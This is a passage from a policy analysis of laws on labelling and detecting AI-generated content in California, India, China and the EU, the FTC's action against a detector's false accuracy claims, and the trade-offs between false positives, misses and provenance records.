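California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), companies with more than a million monthly users must put hidden marks in AI-made pictures, video and audio, let users add a visible label, and provide a free "AI detection tool". The act does not cover text, which Duane Morris sees as an implicit acknowledgement that text marking is still immature.

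The state rewrote the act eight weeks later. CalMatters (2026), a news organisation that tracks Californian bills, records that SB 1000 became law on 30 September and took effect at once. The bill renamed the "AI detection tool" a "disclosure verification tool", dropped the option of a visible label, and extended the act to AI companies of any size. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that the bill also ended an exemption for television, streaming and film services but kept one for video games.

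The new name, "disclosure verification", describes the tool better than "AI detection", which suggests that it can recognise any AI content. Under both versions of the law, the tool only has to show whether the company's own system made or altered an item, and the new name suggests that it reads what a company has disclosed. However, few members of the public will read the statute, and a company can still give its tool a more ambitious name.

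SB 1000 also deals with part of the dispute over what counts as AI-made. Cropping, sharpening, resizing, noise reduction, and changes to colour or brightness no longer require a mark, and the mark must show whether the system created the content or altered it. Removing an object, as Peter Yan did, is not on the list of minor changes, so his picture would still get a mark showing that it was altered.

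A second bill signed on the same day, AB 2713, imposes duties on platforms with more than two million monthly users from 1 January 2027. They must detect provenance data in a standard format, show users what it records, let them inspect it, and not knowingly strip it. CalMatters (2026) shows that an earlier draft would have required an interface that reliably indicates whether AI generated or substantially altered the content. The final text requires one that indicates whether the provenance data identify the content as generated or substantially altered by AI. A platform can therefore comply fully while most AI posts on it carry no notice, because they have no provenance data.

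Some platforms will probably have to change how they read files, because LinkedIn and Instagram both seemed to ignore a format that appears to meet the bill's definition of a standard. But platforms do not have to act on marks outside widely adopted standards, which probably excludes a company's private watermark such as SynthID. If a screenshot removes the metadata and only such a watermark survives, the platform may have no duty to look for it.

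The law also does little about freely downloadable models. An AI company that knows a licensee has disabled the marks has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice, but it does not have to monitor licensees. From January, websites that host models for download may not knowingly offer ones that don't meet the marking requirements. Anyone who already has such a model on their computer can keep using it.

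California's new rules help people learn that an item came from a system that marks its output, but many fakes come from systems that don't. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) put the rules under the heading "Know what's real. Know what's AI," which promises far more than they can do. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the act, is more careful in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). He says that most people won't notice dramatic changes overnight and that the aim is to give them better information, not to tell them what to believe.

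### India and China: platforms must judge undeclared content

Under rules for online services that India amended in February 2026, social networks with more than five million users there must ask uploaders whether a picture, video or recording is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label the item if the answer or the check confirms that it is. Routine editing such as colour correction is exempt. A platform that knowingly fails to act on unlabelled synthetic content risks losing its protection from liability for what users post.

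If an uploader declares that a picture is not AI-made and the file has no marks, the platform can check the declaration only with a classifier or a human reviewer. Neither can confirm much about a single compressed picture. The rules require only reasonable and proportionate measures, so a platform can argue that it did its best.

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, tie the wording of a platform's notice to the evidence. If the file's metadata contains an AI marker, the platform tells users that the item is AI-generated. If there is no marker but the uploader declares AI use, the platform tells users that the item may be AI-generated. If the platform finds only other traces of AI, it labels the item "suspected" AI content.

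This is the only one of the four systems that would show readers of the post about the flooded street whether its label came from a marker or a guess. But the same classifier's flags can be wrong half the time in one feed and almost never in another, and both feeds would show the same "suspected" notice. A cautious label also doesn't stop a platform from punishing the author, as one Chinese platform did to Tang over his post about driving lessons.

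| | Who has to act | What the rules rely on | Does a platform need a classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI companies and publishers | Marks that AI companies add | No |
| California | AI companies, and platforms from 2027 | Marks in standard formats | No |
| India | Large social networks | Users' declarations and technical checks | Probably, for unmarked files |
| China | AI companies and platforms | Markers, then declarations, then traces | To find unmarked, undeclared content |

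### Liability for accuracy claims

Companies that sell detectors are also subject to ordinary advertising law. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused Workado of misleading customers by advertising its AI Content Detector as "98 percent" accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose content.

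Workado claimed it had built its detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025) reports the FTC's allegation that Workado had trained it only on academic abstracts and ChatGPT text. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy.

The agency's legal summary, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (FTC, 2025), describes the 53% as the share of non-academic AI-generated text that the detector classified correctly, which is its sensitivity. The detector is no better than a coin toss only if it also flags about half of human texts, and the summary gives no false positive rate. If the detector flagged 53% of AI texts and 1% of human ones, its flags would be useful. The 98% claim would still be false, because the detector would miss almost half of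 the AI text.

The FTC approved its final order against Workado on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* (2025). Workado may not make claims about how well a detector for text, images or video works unless it has competent and reliable evidence, sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness. It must publish a description of that evidence within a day of making the claim, email its customers about the settlement and file compliance reports. The order lasts 20 years. It requires no payment, but each future violation could cost up to $53,088.

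The case shows that a false accuracy figure can have legal consequences, but it is weak evidence that such figures usually do. Workado settled, so no court tested the FTC's reasoning, and the order binds only Workado. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), Crowell & Moring notes that the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing, and expects it to require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

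If regulators applied the same reasoning to other companies, "timeliness" could be the hardest requirement to meet. When Jabarian and Imas tested OriginalityAI, it missed 37% of the texts by Claude Opus 4, then a new model. Customers could not have learned this from an accuracy figure that was a year old. A false positive rate measured on long academic essays would also not support a claim about 100-word comments.

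### Pressure to flag too much

A law that punishes only missed AI content gives platforms a reason to accept more wrong flags. Suppose a platform believes that a post has a probability p of being AI-made. Leaving it unlabelled costs the platform, on average, p times the cost of a miss. Labelling it costs 1 − p times the cost of a wrong flag. Labelling is therefore cheaper whenever

p > cost of a wrong flag ÷ (cost of a wrong flag + cost of a miss)

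If missing an AI-made post is as bad as wrongly labeling a human-made one, the platform should label posts that are more likely than not to be AI-made. If a miss is 19 times as bad, it should label every post with more than a 5% chance of being AI-made, and up to 95 of every 100 people whose posts are just above that cutoff would have done nothing wrong. If wrong labels do no harm, it should label everything.

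India's rules come closest to creating this incentive, because a platform risks losing its legal protection over unlabelled AI content but faces no comparable penalty under the labelling rules for a wrong label. Public criticism can push platforms the same way when auditors, such as Indicator, test only AI-made items.

So far, auditors have measured the opposite problem and found that every platform they audited left many AI posts unlabelled. India's condition that a platform must act "knowingly" also weakens the pressure to over-flag. Courts and appeals can impose consequences for wrong flags too, as Tang's lawsuit did. Nobody appears to have measured how often a platform mislabelled human work before and after such a law took effect, so the worry that these laws cause over-flagging is reasonable but has little evidence behind it.

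Rules that rely on marks avoid most of this pressure, but they can produce wrong labels in another way. A legislative analysis, *SB 1000 (Becker)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), describes feeding a genuine picture into an AI system that returns it unchanged except for the watermark. Someone could then post the marked copy to discredit the original. If the system also wrote standard metadata, a platform that followed California's rules exactly would tell users that the copy was AI-made.

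Correct marks can also harm people. Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, told the committee that people who cannot speak because of conditions such as ALS use AI voices in place of their own. An AI mark on such a recording could make a person's own words look synthetic. The sponsor first proposed that the mark identify the system as assistive technology, but that could reveal the speaker's disability, which also concerned the group. The final law postpones the problem by exempting assistive systems until 2029, when it will require the same mark.

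### False reassurance

In the legislative analysis, the sponsor supports dropping visible labels on the grounds that they create "a binary signal implying that unlabeled content is authentic", whether or not it is. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which supported most of the bill, objected that visible labels remain the most accessible way for people to find out where content came from.

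Both arguments have some support. Few people will upload a picture to a checking tool, and only 5% of the social media users in CNET's survey used a deepfake detection tool. But people who see labels on some posts may read too much into their absence on others. Pennycook and colleagues found this effect with fact-checkers' warnings. Altay and Gilardi did not find it with AI labels, even after telling participants that any AI headline would carry one.

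Readers who overestimate what the law achieves face a greater danger. Someone who takes the governor's heading literally will treat an unlabelled picture as real, even though most AI pictures on the platform may have no label.

Removing the visible label option from AI tools does not solve the problem, because platforms must start showing notices in January. Users will then see AI notices on some pictures and not on others, which gives them the same binary signal as the labels.

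### Lost trust after visible errors

SB 1000 includes a finding that contradictory visible and hidden information about a file's origin is "detrimental to trust" in both that origin and the people shown in the file. The bill cites no study, but most respondents in the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues expected wrong labels to have a similar effect.

Respondents who had seen wrong labels were hardly more likely to suspect that any labels were wrong than those who had not, and most respondents still wanted labels. If readers rarely notice errors, a platform's reputation may depend less on its error rate than on a few errors that reach the news.

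Institutions that have to answer for mistakes have lost trust in detectors faster. Several universities dropped Turnitin's AI detector, and Vanderbilt did so because of an estimate of how many papers it might wrongly flag, without waiting for a scandal. A university that had expected some errors and used the score only to decide when to look at drafts would have had less reason to drop it.

Exaggerated claims can also hurt companies whose detectors work. The FTC official who compared Workado's product to a coin toss said that misleading claims make it harder for legitimate providers to reach consumers. Buyers can't easily tell a detector that makes one mistake in 10,000 from one that only advertises that rate, and people who remember the detectors of 2023 have reason to doubt both.

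### Neglect of other safeguards

The legislative analysis of SB 1000 suggests that a reliable way to identify AI content could resolve many of the problems with deepfakes, but its own examples make that doubtful. It describes boys who used "nudification" apps to make fake nude pictures of classmates and shared them in school lunchrooms. The boys knew the pictures were fake, and many of the people who saw them probably did too, so a label would not have made the pictures less humiliating.

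In another case, a multinational company in Hong Kong lost $25.6 million after scammers staged a video call in which everyone except the targeted employee was a deepfake. Few people would run a checking tool in the middle of a meeting with their boss, and scammers have good reason to use systems that don't mark their output. Requiring staff to confirm large transfers by calling a known number would protect the company however convincing the fake was.

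It is harder to show that promises about detection have crowded out other measures. California's governor signed SB 1000 on the same day as laws on impersonation and on the use of people's likeness, including sexual deepfakes made without consent. The EU Code also does not present marking as a substitute for other rules. The clearest sign that other measures were neglected is at Australian Catholic University, where staff who had a detector's score often seem not to have looked for other evidence.

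### The case for imperfect labels

Supporters of these laws can accept nearly all of this and still defend them. A mark found in a file is strong evidence about that file, even if most AI content has no mark, and checking for marks puts almost no burden on human authors. Becker presents the law as one more tool for voters and journalists, who often need to settle a question about one picture rather than sort a whole feed.

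They can also argue that legal duties make companies improve. Anthropic marks text from models launched since the day Article 50 took effect, and OpenAI chose the EU for its ChatGPT text watermark. OpenAI's decision is good evidence that the law has an effect, because the company started where the law applies. The decision also counts against Duane Morris's prediction that international companies will settle on one system for all jurisdictions. Other improvements are harder to credit to legislation. Google, for example, introduced SynthID in 2023, long before it had to.

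More than half of the companies in the test by Indicator and WITNESS appeared to have no public checking tool, although California's law already required one. The penalty is small for a large company, since $5,000 a day for a single continuing violation adds up to about $1.8 million a year.

Regulators can improve too. California corrected its law within two months, and the chairs of the EU working group on marking credit the Californian act with helping them define their own rules. If lawmakers had waited for mature technology, companies would have had less reason to develop it. This argument is stronger for marks than for classifiers, because companies can make marks more durable and add them to more content, while better generators may leave classifiers with less to detect.

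### Publishing error rates and fixing a limit

The order against Workado already requires the company to publish the evidence for its claims. The EU Code requires signatories to document their error rates and give regulators the documentation on request, but it does not require them to publish the rates. Publishing the false positive rate for each kind and length of content would let a photographer or student judge how reliable a flag on their work is.

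Lawmakers could also fix a tolerated error in advance, as Jabarian and Imas advise schools and platforms to do, but one number would not suit every platform. For a detector with 95% sensitivity, these are the highest false positive rates at which a given share of flags would be right:

| Share of posts that are AI-made | For 95% of flags to be right | For 99% of flags to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
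| 10% | 0.56% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.96% |

If AI makes half the uploads to a music service, a rule that only required 95% of flags to be right would let the service wrongly flag about one in 20 tracks by human musicians. A rule for that service also needs to limit the false positive rate.

### Appeals and evidence beyond the score

Neither of the California bills gives people a right to contest a wrong notice, though AI companies must collect feedback on their checking tools. The EU Code lets users download a signed record of a check, with a fingerprint of the file, the identity of the tool and the time. This could help in disputes because the score for a text can change, as Lizabeth reported of her Substack post, and the record would prove what score the tool gave on the day someone acted on it.

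Appeals help only if the person can offer evidence and the institution has to answer it. The court in Tatarstan and the University at Buffalo both refuse to treat a detector's report as sufficient proof of misconduct. Similarly, one of the California laws signed on 30 September forbids employers to rely only on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone. If an AI detector counts as AI under that law, which seems likely, a newspaper could not fire a writer because of a score alone. The law covers employment, so it would not help a student, and perhaps not a freelance writer like Sally McGraw.

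A school that needs evidence beyond a detector score will leave some cheating unpunished, and gathering that evidence takes teachers' time.

### Proof of origin for authentic content

Another approach is to mark genuine recordings as well as AI content. From 1 January 2028, makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders sold in California must let people include a record of origin in what they capture. The woman who photographed the flooded street could then show that her picture came from a camera, something no classifier can establish.

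The record would protect her only if it survived posting, so the ban on stripping marks matters as much as the duty to add them. It would not prove that her caption was true, and it could expose her. SB 1000 bars checking tools from showing personal information without consent, and requires companies that ask for consent to warn people that this information cannot be retracted from copies already in circulation. A witness to police violence may have good reasons to share a picture without any record attached.

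Older phones will stay in use for years after 2028, and their owners will have genuine photographs without proof of origin. If viewers come to expect a camera record, its absence could count against those photographs, much as a classifier's wrong flag does now. Writers have even less to gain, because plain text can't hold a record of origin, and the nearest equivalent is a file of dated drafts.
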